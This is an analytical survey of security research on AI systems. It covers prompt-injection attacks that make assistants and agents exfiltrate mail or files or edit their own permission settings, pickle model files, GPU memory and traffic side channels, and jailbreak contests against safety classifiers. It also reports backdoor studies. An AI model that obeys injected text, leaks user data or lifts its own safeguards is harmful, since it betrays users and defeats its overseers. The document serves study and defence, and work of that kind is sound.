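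EchoLeak's novelty was that it stole data without the user having to click a link. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection that stole data from a production system, and Ravia calls it the first practical attack on a language-model application, but both claims seem too strong. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Removing any one of these three features stops this kind of theft. *Trust No AI* (2024), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an earlier attack on the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make Copilot fetch private information from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click. Microsoft received a report of the flaw in February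 2024 and fixed it in July.

### Agents that act from the provider's servers or on a developer's machine

A browser's rules can't block a request that doesn't go through the browser. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware found in 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no trace of it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June and fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

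Coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands, can do more than leak data. In August 2025 Rehberger, who had earlier run a team at Microsoft that attacked the company's own systems, published flaws in several companies' coding agents and assistants, almost one a day. In GitHub Copilot, text in a project could make the agent edit its own settings so that it stopped asking the developer before running commands. Microsoft released a fix that month. The attack used prompt injection, but the serious flaw was that the agent could change its own permissions, which is something any experienced security tester would look for.

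Repairs like this deal with one route at a time. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published an advisory for another command injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could disclose information over a network. Its one-sentence description doesn't make clear whether the command came from an email, a document or somewhere else. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a separate advisory with a 2026 number, covers a further leak that required no action from customers.

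### Model files that run code

Developers share models as files, and for years many of those files used pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a set of instructions for rebuilding an object in a computer's memory, and the instructions can include running other code. Loading a downloaded model can therefore run a stranger's code before the model processes any input.

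Python's documentation already warned against loading pickles from untrusted sources, and an attacker can exploit one without knowing anything about neural networks. In 2021 the security company Trail of Bits published a tool for inspecting and altering pickle files, with machine-learning models as the main example. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, then introduced safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and descriptions of them. In early 2025 the toolkit PyTorch changed its default so that loading a file no longer runs arbitrary code from it.

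### Data left behind on graphics chips

Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Each part of a GPU has a small, fast store called local memory. On some chips, one program could read what the previous program had left there, even if another user had run it. Tyler Sorensen found the flaw in the summer of 2023, and Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* made it public on 16 January 2024.

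Sorensen's test used two small programs. One wrote a known number into local memory, and the other looked for that number by reading local memory without writing to it first. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google later found it on some Imagination chips. The program that reads the memory can be less than ten lines long, and Trail of Bits thought an amateur programmer could write it.

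Reconstructing a user's conversation from the leftover data required knowledge of the model. The AMD chip in the demonstration had 84 units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, about 5.5 megabytes in all. A model with 33 layers used that memory once per layer, which exposed about 181 megabytes per query. The researchers used leaked fragments of the weights to identify which open model the victim was running, then downloaded it. Its last layer computes the logits as z = W g, the same form that the attack on OpenAI's models assumed. The matrix W was too big to steal from local memory, but the downloaded model included it. The hidden vector g was only about 4 kilobytes, so the listener could copy all of it and compute the logits itself.

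The recovered text was close to the original, with some repeated, missing or wrong words. In one case the listener got "Facebook" instead of another well-known name, because a slightly damaged vector can give a token with a similar meaning. The researchers simplified the demonstration by replacing one of the victim's calculation routines with their own, which used local memory in a more standard way. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the victim. Trail of Bits thought the large cloud providers were unlikely to be vulnerable, because they rarely share a GPU between customers, but couldn't confirm it.

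The fix is to clear local memory after each program. Some AMD drivers already did this, but as a separate step, so a listener could run before it. The manufacturers had 125 days to respond before publication. By the time of publication, Apple had fixed its newest chips but not the M2 in its laptops, Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and AMD was still considering what to do. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the fix as deferred that July.

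Sorensen is hard to classify as either ML-trained or security-trained. According to his slides for the 2024 BSides security conference, he had been on the faculty at the University of California, Santa Cruz, since 2020 and an invited member of the Khronos Group, which maintains programming standards for GPUs, since 2019. He became a security researcher at Trail of Bits only in the summer of the discovery. The relevant expertise was in how graphics chips handle memory.

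### Reading encrypted chats

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as a chatbot user, or at the user's internet provider, can see the encrypted messages but can't read them. However, encryption of the usual kind hardly changes a message's length:

size(encrypted) = size(original) + C

where C is a constant. This is harmless if a reply arrives in one piece. Chatbots normally send it token by token, so that the user doesn't have to wait, and an eavesdropper can then measure every token. Suppose a server sends the four tokens of "Your test was clear" separately and adds 100 characters of packaging to each. Tokens usually include the space before a word, so the messages are 104, 105, 104 and 106 characters long. Subtracting 100 gives 4, 5, 4 and 6. If the server resends the whole reply so far each time, the eavesdropper subtracts the previous size instead.

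This is a side channel, a leak through how a system works, such as its timing or power use, instead of through its output. Many sentences fit the same sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, calculated that a sentence with gaps for one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. To choose among the possible sentences, they trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into text. They gave it its own guess at the previous sentence as context and trained it on sample replies from the target chatbot, because chatbots often reuse the same phrases. The model reconstructed 27% of the replies accurately and revealed the topic of 53%. The attack worked on OpenAI's and Microsoft's services. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each token it sent.

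In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both then at Microsoft, tried the easier task of recognising a conversation's topic. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They did the same for 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart and tested them on wordings that had not appeared in training. Grouping several tokens in each message didn't always prevent the attack, though Google's models, which sent the largest groups, were among the more resistant.

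McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results onto a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives the range as 5% to 50%, which fits the eight most exposed models. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce two or three false alarms and contain only one real target. McDonald and Bar Or call the figures projections and advise caution. The unrelated questions came from a general question-and-answer site, so the classifier may have learned to recognise questions about crime and law more than money laundering itself.

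McDonald and Bar Or began reporting the flaw to providers in June 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added protections, mostly by inserting text of random length. In the researchers' test on one model, the random-length text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. McDonald and Bar Or also tried mixing fake messages with the real ones, which helped only partly and took two to three times as much traffic.

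Carlini and Nasr found a related leak from the machine-learning side, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026). Many services speed up replies with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text arrives faster, so the timing of the encrypted messages reveals something about their contents. Finding that explanation takes knowledge of how the model generates text as well as how to monitor a network.

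### Which knowledge each flaw took

It sometimes took people with different knowledge to notice a leak, use it fully and explain it. So the table separates what a finder needed to know about the model from what they needed to know about how a company runs it.

| Flaw | About the model | About how it is served | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that leak mail or files | That it may obey any text it reads | That outside mail enters the input and that the reply can open an address | Web security |
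| Coding agents that change their own settings | The same | Which files the agent may edit | Software security |
| Model files that run code | Nothing | How a toolkit loads a file | Python |
| Reading leftover GPU memory | Nothing | Nothing | GPU programming |
| Rebuilding a chat from that memory | How the last layer produces logits | How a library multiplies matrices | GPU programming |
| Packet sizes | That it writes one token at a time | That the server sends tokens as they appear | Networking and training a model to interpret the lengths |
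| Timing of speculative sampling | That some text is easier to predict | That a small model drafts the reply | Networking and statistics |

Nobody in these cases needed the weights of the system under attack to notice its flaw. LeftoverLocals used an open model's weights only to show how much the leak mattered. The cases of leaking assistants, coding agents and model files give good support to the idea that finding such flaws is work for people with security training.

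The leak through packet sizes is a harder case. Researchers had long identified websites from the size and timing of encrypted traffic, and a tester with that background could have noticed that a chatbot's messages grew by a few characters at a time, because the reply was sent roughly word by word. But recovering the conversation from those lengths took people who could train a language model. Weiss and colleagues, of Ben-Gurion University's Offensive AI Research Lab, knew both traffic analysis and model training.

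Once the leak is public, people can do the machine-learning part on its own. A French student project, also called *Whisper Leak*, involves studying the attack. Its outline describes the work as machine learning that requires no particular knowledge of cryptography or security. The students start with a paper that identifies which packets to look at.

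## Human, automated and gradient-based testing on the same targets

Ravia's team made Copilot leak an organisation's files without having the model's weights, and attacks that use model files to run code require no understanding of models. Cases like these support the argument that people testing AI products don't need to know the model's internals. Attackers use the easiest method that gets them what they want, which for products in public use is to type requests at the model or attack the software around it. Testers should try the same methods.

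The premise about cost can be put as a formula. If one attempt by method m costs c_m hours and succeeds with probability p_m, an attacker who keeps trying spends on average

c_m / p_m

hours per success. Suppose a hand-written prompt takes an hour and works one time in three, while an attack that uses optimisation takes 60 hours to build and run. Prompting costs three hours and is clearly the better choice. Now suppose the developer adds a filter, and only one prompt in 100 works. Prompting costs 100 hours, and the 60-hour attack is cheaper if it still works. These numbers are invented, but they show that the cheapest method can change whenever a defence improves. An attacker can also reuse a finished tool, which spreads its cost over many targets.

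### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

The best-known source for this argument is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). It grew out of a seminar that summer, where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to a gradient calculation.

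Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. According to their conference slides, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, most of which looked unlike anything in its training set. A small part of the rest were cropped, masked and blurred pages, which NIST's taxonomy also describes.

The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks in bulk, including the repeated probing that a query-based attack depends on, and they use many rules that involve no machine learning. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The verdict is also delayed, so a spammer may never learn that a model made it.

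The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector whose internals they couldn't see. The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that counting queries, as most research papers do, leaves out the attacker's time. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning systems that appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, they found that three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human labour.

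This is good evidence that simple methods were enough against the classifiers of 2021 and 2022, but weaker evidence that nobody used anything else. If 3% of deliberate evasions relied on gradients, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in 20, and an investigator might not recognise a page optimised that way. The researchers acknowledge this at the end of their slides, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

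Their poster also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the main difficulty was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious shared feature, not the optimisation. If he is right, attackers avoid these methods because of the engineering work, and a well-made public tool could change that.

Others have since treated the absence of evidence as more settled than this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue that costly protection against gradient attacks isn't worthwhile for network intrusion detection systems. The paper sensibly reasons that outsiders can't query such systems or obtain their gradients. But its evidence about what attackers have actually done comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it doesn't add an independent observation.

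### Microsoft's hundred products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws, carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The second of its eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation, usually require the model's weights, and target only the model, while the most effective attacks combined weaknesses in several parts of a product. Hand-written jailbreaks also spread much more widely on internet forums than computed suffixes like those of 2023.

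The review describes five operations in some detail. The last column below is an estimate of the main knowledge each one took.

| Product | What the team did | Main knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images | Put a request inside a picture, and the model often complied although it usually refused the same request as text | Patience in trying different kinds of input |
| Language model | Talked it into acting as a scammer and connected it to speech software | Prompting and some programming |
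| Chatbot | Wrote to it as a person in distress and judged its replies | Psychology and medicine |
| Image generator | Asked for pictures of people at work without stating their sex, 50 times per request, and counted | Awareness of social bias |
| Video-processing service | Exploited an outdated component to reach the company's internal systems | Ordinary software security |

None of these required gradients. However, the review has no figures comparing methods on the same product, and it doesn't report how often the team tried gradients and gave up. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their advice to begin with simple techniques partly on what real attackers are likely to do, and they cite the phishing study for this, so the two sources overlap.

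The review also shows that testers can use knowledge of models without computing gradients. The team begins an operation by asking what the model can do. A large model may understand text in an unusual encoding that a small one can't read, so testing the small one that way wastes time. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Choosing tests this way requires a general understanding of how models work, but not the mathematics. The team's own software, PyRIT, includes PAIR and TAP, so its users can run attacks that machine-learning researchers designed.

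Bullwinkel and colleagues list the packet-size leak as an ordinary security flaw that exploited no weakness in the model. That description is fair for the leak itself, but not for reading chats from it.

### Twelve defences and five hundred contestants

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) came closer to comparing different methods on the same target under the same rules, which neither the phishing study nor Microsoft's review did. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using the methods they thought most likely to work on each. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

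The study used four kinds of attack. The first was GCG, the gradient method that produced the 2023 adversarial suffixes. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when an attempt came close to succeeding. In the third, a language model proposed changes to earlier attempts, another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied set of the best. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

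The comparison includes the gradient method, GCG, against only one defence, RPO, which adds a computed text to each request to make the model refuse harmful ones. GCG succeeded in 96% of cases and the trained attacker in 98%, so using gradients gave no advantage on this target, though one defence is too few for a general conclusion. Whether an attack uses the target's gradients can also be a misleading measure of the expertise it requires. The trained attacker never needed them, but training it meant computing gradients on the attacking model, which takes someone with ML training to set up.

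The contest used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent does office tasks, such as handling messages or booking travel, and reads some text that an attacker controls. Contestants wrote that text in a browser and watched what the agent did. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each a task paired with a model and a defence.

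| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| All contestants together, counting a scenario if anyone solved it | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run of up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The two other contestants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once, so the 100% doesn't show that a person is better at this than a program. In the contest's published breakdown by defence, no more than 1.4% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini, one of the harder models, succeeded in any challenge. But if each submission has a 1% chance, 300 independent submissions will include at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs of the search and that several runs would probably have done considerably better.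 If each run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would solve 97% of them (1 − 0.31³). The true gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder for the search than others.

The comparison with individuals is fairer but includes only three people. The best of them solved about 22 scenarios, and the search solved 20. Unlike a program, contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. People used few queries, though, and the best contestant needed as few as 50. Two of the paper's authors work for HackAPrompt and organised the contest, so they have some interest in showing that contests are worth running, but the paper explains the limits of its comparison quite fully.

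The study tested a defence called MELON, which runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. Against one model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of the defence, and in 95% once the researchers gave it a full one. The description covers the design of the system around the model, so a security tester could understand it without looking at the model's weights.

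Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text. An attacker's text can't change such a plan, so their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios, whether a person or a program wrote them. These defences suit only some tasks.

### Dreadnode's puzzles

The security company Dreadnode reached a seemingly opposite result. It runs Crucible, a free site where users try to get language models to reveal secrets, misuse tools or break other rules. Its paper *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Success was counted per user and challenge, so a person who tried four challenges counted four times. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared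 with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

Few people automated anything. The paper's abstract gives the share of users as 5.2%, but that figure matches the 347 automated cases out of roughly 6,600 pairs of user and challenge. Of these cases, 160 were fully automated and 76.9% of them succeeded, compared with 63.1% of the 187 that combined programs with manual attempts.

The users chose their own method, and those who wrote a program were probably more skilled or more determined to begin with. The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation biases the comparison further. Users did not report their method, so the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort the rest. Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest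 therefore counted as a manual failure. The average automated session contained about 470 attempts and the average manual session eight, so the 22-point gap may largely reflect persistence.

The difference doesn't seem to come from automated users picking easier challenges. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that if manual users had spread themselves over the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve.

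The gap nearly disappears if a challenge counts as solved when anyone solved it, the rule that favored people in Nasr and colleagues' contest. By that rule, users working by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges and users with automation solved 29. The two studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest, because Nasr and colleagues pooled their human attackers and the other study counted them separately.

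A program helps when an attack takes many attempts. In one session, a chatbot revealed the contents of a hidden database table only on the 614th attempt, and few people would have typed that many variations. In another, a user working by hand got a secret out of a chatbot in 12 attempts by reframing the request as a game. Mulla and colleagues also found that successful manual attempts were usually faster than automated ones, but they point out that people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in five minutes.

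Dreadnode has an interest in the result. It gives Crucible users sample code for automating attacks, and the paper recommends automating them. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, who co-wrote the paper, had copied Proofpoint's email classifier in 2019. Their background doesn't make the data wrong, but the paper doesn't show that anyone outside the company has checked the labels.

### What the comparisons leave open

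Neither study compares security-trained people with ML-trained people. Nasr and colleagues anonymised their contestants and say only that entrants in such events range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. Mulla and colleagues describe their users by what they did on the site and don't break the results down by training. A machine-learning researcher could have worked by hand, and a web tester who had never trained a model could have used a script, because writing a loop that sends variations of a prompt is a programming task and Crucible supplied templates for it.

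Evidence that attackers don't use gradients doesn't show that they know nothing about machine learning. In a contest from the same series as the 2021 phishing one, Kaspersky, the Russian security company, entered a malware team of two data scientists and one security expert, and its phishing team included two more data scientists. Entrants can't compute gradients for a detector whose internals are hidden, whatever their training.

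Apruzzese and colleagues studied observed attackers, so they could examine only attacks that somebody noticed. Criminals who send phishing pages in bulk care more about cost than certainty, but an intelligence agency with one valuable target might care more about certainty. A tester who copies only the common attacker would not test the agency's methods. That may be a reasonable choice for a shopping assistant, where an attack gains little, but a poor one for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

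The comparisons also cover only some classes of flaw. Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreaks and prompt injection, and Crucible's language-model challenges are prompt attacks, including some that extract a secret from a system prompt. Neither these tests nor Microsoft's five case studies cover training data extraction, model stealing or backdoors. For some of these flaws, there may be no simple method to compare with the more demanding one. Users can sometimes get a chatbot's instructions by asking for them, but nobody has obtained a model's last layer that way. The evidence on backdoors is mixed, as the AuditBench results showed.

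### What happens when the target gets harder

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that attackers prefer simple methods because most models are cheap to jailbreak. They compare this with ordinary security, where the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it. If they are right, the best test of the argument is a system that has been made expensive to attack.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on one such target, its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters check requests to its Claude models and the models' replies, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most or all of a list of forbidden questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model graded each reply by how many of the topics expected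 in a full answer it covered.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to win a reward of up to $15,000. None found a single strategy that worked on all ten questions. Willison objected that this standard was too strict, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have been worrying.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version with eight questions to the public. The Decoder (2025) reproduced a post in which Jan Leike of Anthropic reported about 3,700 hours of effort by 9 February. By then someone had passed all eight levels, but nobody had a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that, in the end, four teams out of 339 participants passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal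 jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then tried to break and rebuild the system. The researchers asked testers for strategies that worked on eight questions and compared several versions of the system. The figures below are for strategies that got answers to all eight. For the third and fourth rows, a strategy counted if its answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

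| System | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | More than 3,000 hours (estimate), ten questions | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours by 9 February | One, and one borderline case |
| Earlier design, tested again | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
| Filter that reads each reply together with its request | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
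| Two filters in sequence, the cheaper one first | 569,000 queries | None within the paid programme |
| Final system | More than 1,700 hours | None |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because testers reported their own hours and the tests used different questions, payments and sometimes different underlying models. The numbers of successes are also small. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to count "high-risk" attacks, which answered more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 against the earlier design and two against the design that reads request and reply together, so the earlier design had about 2.1 times as many per query. But at the earlier rate, the 226,000 queries against the later design would have produced only about four. If the discoveries were independent, chance alone would give two or fewer roughly one time in five. The improvement is plausible, but two successes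 are too few to establish it.

Attacks did come to take more time. A beginner in Yu and colleagues' experiment could get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5 in one sitting. The testers who beat the earlier classifiers needed 27 hours on average, and they had volunteered for the work and hoped to be paid. An attacker who succeeded would also often have got a worse answer than the model would normally give. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that got past the earlier design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

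These results fit the premise that attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources, but they weaken the claim that this will always be prompting by hand. In 2026, expert testers outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters in sequence. There is also reason for caution about the final system's record after 1,700 hours, because the prototype had a clean record after 3,000 hours, yet testers later beat a system of the same general design in an average of 27 hours.

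The people who built the final system directly used the model's internals, whatever the testers knew. Part of the system is a linear probe, which applies logistic regression, the simple kind of model that Tramèr and colleagues copied, to the activations the model produces as it writes. At each token the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the arithmetic, and it picks up some signs of harm that a separate filter misses. The final system, with the probe, needed about a fortieth of the computation of the version that had taken 100 hours to break. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system.

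## Who found what, 2017 to 2026

Neither the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran nor Dreadnode's puzzle site recorded which field participants had trained in, so neither can show whether machine-learning people or security people find more flaws. A rougher test is to list published flaws from 2017 to 2026 and count how many each group reported. However, classifying the finders by field is difficult, and one change to the rules reverses the result.

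### Rules for choosing and sorting

The list includes a discovery if someone showed a flaw working, or proved that it can exist, and made this public between 2017 and October 2026. It has four discoveries from each of the seven classes of flaw so that every class is represented, which means the totals per class don't show how common each kind of flaw is. Two more, the Cylance bypass and the glitch tokens, fit none of the classes and bring the total to thirty. Membership inference is counted under training data extraction, and tampering with training data under backdoors, because those are the closest matches.

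The year is the one in which the finders went public. LeftoverLocals therefore falls in 2024, although Sorensen found it in 2023.

Each finder or team gets one of five codes:

- ML, for people whose documented training or main work is in machine learning;
- security, for people whose documented training or main work is in attacking or defending software and networks;
- both, for a person who has worked in both fields, a team with members from each, or finders whom published descriptions place on different sides;
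- neither, for people whose documented training lies elsewhere, including undergraduates in general computing or engineering;
- unknown.

Only a degree, a job or a person's own account of their work counts as documentation of their training. The name of a university or company alone does not, because AI laboratories employ security people and security companies employ data scientists. A team's code is based on the members whose training is documented, even if nothing is known about the others.

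The table's last column gives the earliest stage at which someone with only a general understanding of how models work would have got stuck. It covers noticing, carrying out and proving. It leaves out explaining, because that takes deeper knowledge for most flaws, and repairing, because that is usually the vendor's job. The entries are judgements, and someone else would probably change a few.

### Finders who are hard to sort

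Nicholas Carlini, a co-author on eight of the thirty discoveries, has worked in both security and machine learning. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, he said that he came to computer science through a school project on differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in its input alter its output. He earned a degree in mathematics and computer science, spent a couple of summers at the security firm Matasano, and began his doctorate on the security of ordinary software. He switched to machine learning in 2016 because few people were working on it and it seemed promising.

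That earlier training led directly to at least one result. In 2020 Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov copied small neural networks almost exactly, using an attack that Carlini calls nearly the same as differential cryptanalysis. They sent the network very slightly different inputs, some of which switched a particular neuron on while others left it off, and worked out the neuron's weights from the difference in the outputs. Carlini writes on his home page that the copies provably matched the originals to 30 bits of precision. The method needed small networks and far more precise inputs than real services accept. Knowing what to look for took knowledge of neural networks, but a machine-learning researcher who had never studied ciphers might not have thought of the method.

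Carlini also thinks most attacks need only about a first course each in calculus and linear algebra. He says some papers justify a defence with complicated mathematics but implement something quite different, so an attacker does better to read the code. If he is right, a security tester could acquire the missing knowledge in months. Carlini has a mathematics degree and may underestimate how hard the mathematics is for others, but his interviewer, a former colleague who calls himself mathematically incompetent, found that practical attacks on cryptography need little mathematics too.

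According to MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way*, Aleksander Mądry wrote his doctorate on graph algorithms and took up machine learning only after joining MIT in 2015. In 2017 his group published its gradient search on image classifiers. He counts as a machine learning researcher because that had become his main work, but he trained in optimisation, the field the method comes from.

How the 2023 suffix attack is coded depends on who counts as a finder. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson supervise Andy Zou's doctorate, according to *Andy Zou*, a profile from the AI safety research programme MATS, and Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. Carlini and Nasr are named as authors on the paper but are not among the four people listed on Zou's own page. The team is coded as ML if only those four count, and as both if Carlini and Nasr are included.

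Preamble's row depends on who at the company found prompt injection. If the whole team did, the row is "both", because McHugh had done doctoral work on text generators and the company had experience of secure coding. If Cefalu alone found it, as he says, the row is "unknown".

Hobbyists are easier to classify when a journalist has interviewed them. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reports that the student behind DAN, a persona that users asked ChatGPT to adopt to make it ignore its rules, was studying electrical engineering and spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. Fortune (2023) describes Alex Albert, who wrote many early jailbreaks, as a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington. He got past GPT-4's restrictions almost at once, according to VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*. Pliny the Liberator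 had jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft by the time of VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, but works under a pseudonym and so counts as unknown.

### Thirty discoveries

| Year | Flaw | Class | Finders and documented training | Access used | Knowledge of internals first needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Gradient search reliably fools image classifiers | Computed attack | ML: Mądry and colleagues; algorithms, then machine learning | Weights | Carrying out |
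| 2018 | Most new defences from one conference turn out to fail | Computed attack | Both: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | Weights | Noticing |
| 2023 | Computed suffixes transfer to commercial chatbots | Computed attack | Both: Zou and colleagues, with Carlini | Weights of open models | Carrying out |
| 2024 | A search using scores forces exact outputs | Computed attack | Both: Hayase and colleagues, with Carlini | Scores | Unclear |
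| 2017 | Scores show whether a record was in the training data | Training data extraction | Unknown: Shokri and colleagues | Scores | Carrying out |
| 2021 | GPT-2 recites personal details | Training data extraction | Both: Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues | Scores | Carrying out |
| 2023 | ChatGPT, asked to repeat a word, prints training text | Training data extraction | Both: Nasr, Carlini and colleagues | Final output | Proving |
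| 2026 | Commercial models reproduce most of a novel | Training data extraction | Unknown: Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues | Final output | None |
| 2019 | Scores in email headers let outsiders copy a filter | Model stealing | Both: Pearce and Landers; published descriptions differ | Scores | Unclear |
| 2020 | Small networks copied almost exactly | Model stealing | Both: Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | Carrying out |
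| 2024 | Last layer of OpenAI models recovered | Model stealing | Both: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues | Scores | Noticing |
| 2026 | Weaker models write out stronger models' hidden reasoning | Model stealing | Unknown: Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues | Final output and encrypted traces | None |
| 2017 | Sticker makes a classifier misread a stop sign | Backdoor | Unknown: Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | Whole training process | Carrying out |
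| 2022 | Backdoors that no efficient test can detect | Backdoor | Unknown: Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Whole training process | Carrying out |
| 2023 | Buyers of expired web domains can change training data | Backdoor | Both: Carlini and colleagues | Training data | None |
| 2025 | Text planted in public code weakens DeepSeek R1's safeguards | Backdoor | Unknown: Pliny the Liberator | Training data | None |
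| 2022 | DAN persona gets ChatGPT to ignore its rules | Jailbreak | Neither: student of electrical engineering | Final output | None |
| 2023 | GPT-4 jailbroken a day after launch | Jailbreak | Neither: Albert; student of computer science | Final output | None |
| 2023 | New attacks designed from two failures of safety training | Jailbreak | ML: Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt; machine-learning research | Final output | None |
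| 2024 | Many made-up exchanges outweigh refusal training | Jailbreak | Unknown: Anthropic researchers | Final output | None |
| 2022 | Typed line cancels GPT-3's instructions, reported privately | Prompt injection | Both: Preamble's team; text generation and secure coding | Final output | None |
| 2022 | The same flaw, shown in public | Prompt injection | ML: Goodside; data science | Final output | None |
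| 2023 | Web page controls a chatbot that reads it | Prompt injection | Both: Greshake, Endres and colleagues; penetration testing and AI research | Final output | None |
| 2024 | Email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot hide inbox data in a link | Prompt injection | Security: Rehberger; led an attack team at Microsoft | Final output | None |
| 2021 | Model files run code when loaded | Surrounding software | Unknown: staff of Trail of Bits | Model file | None |
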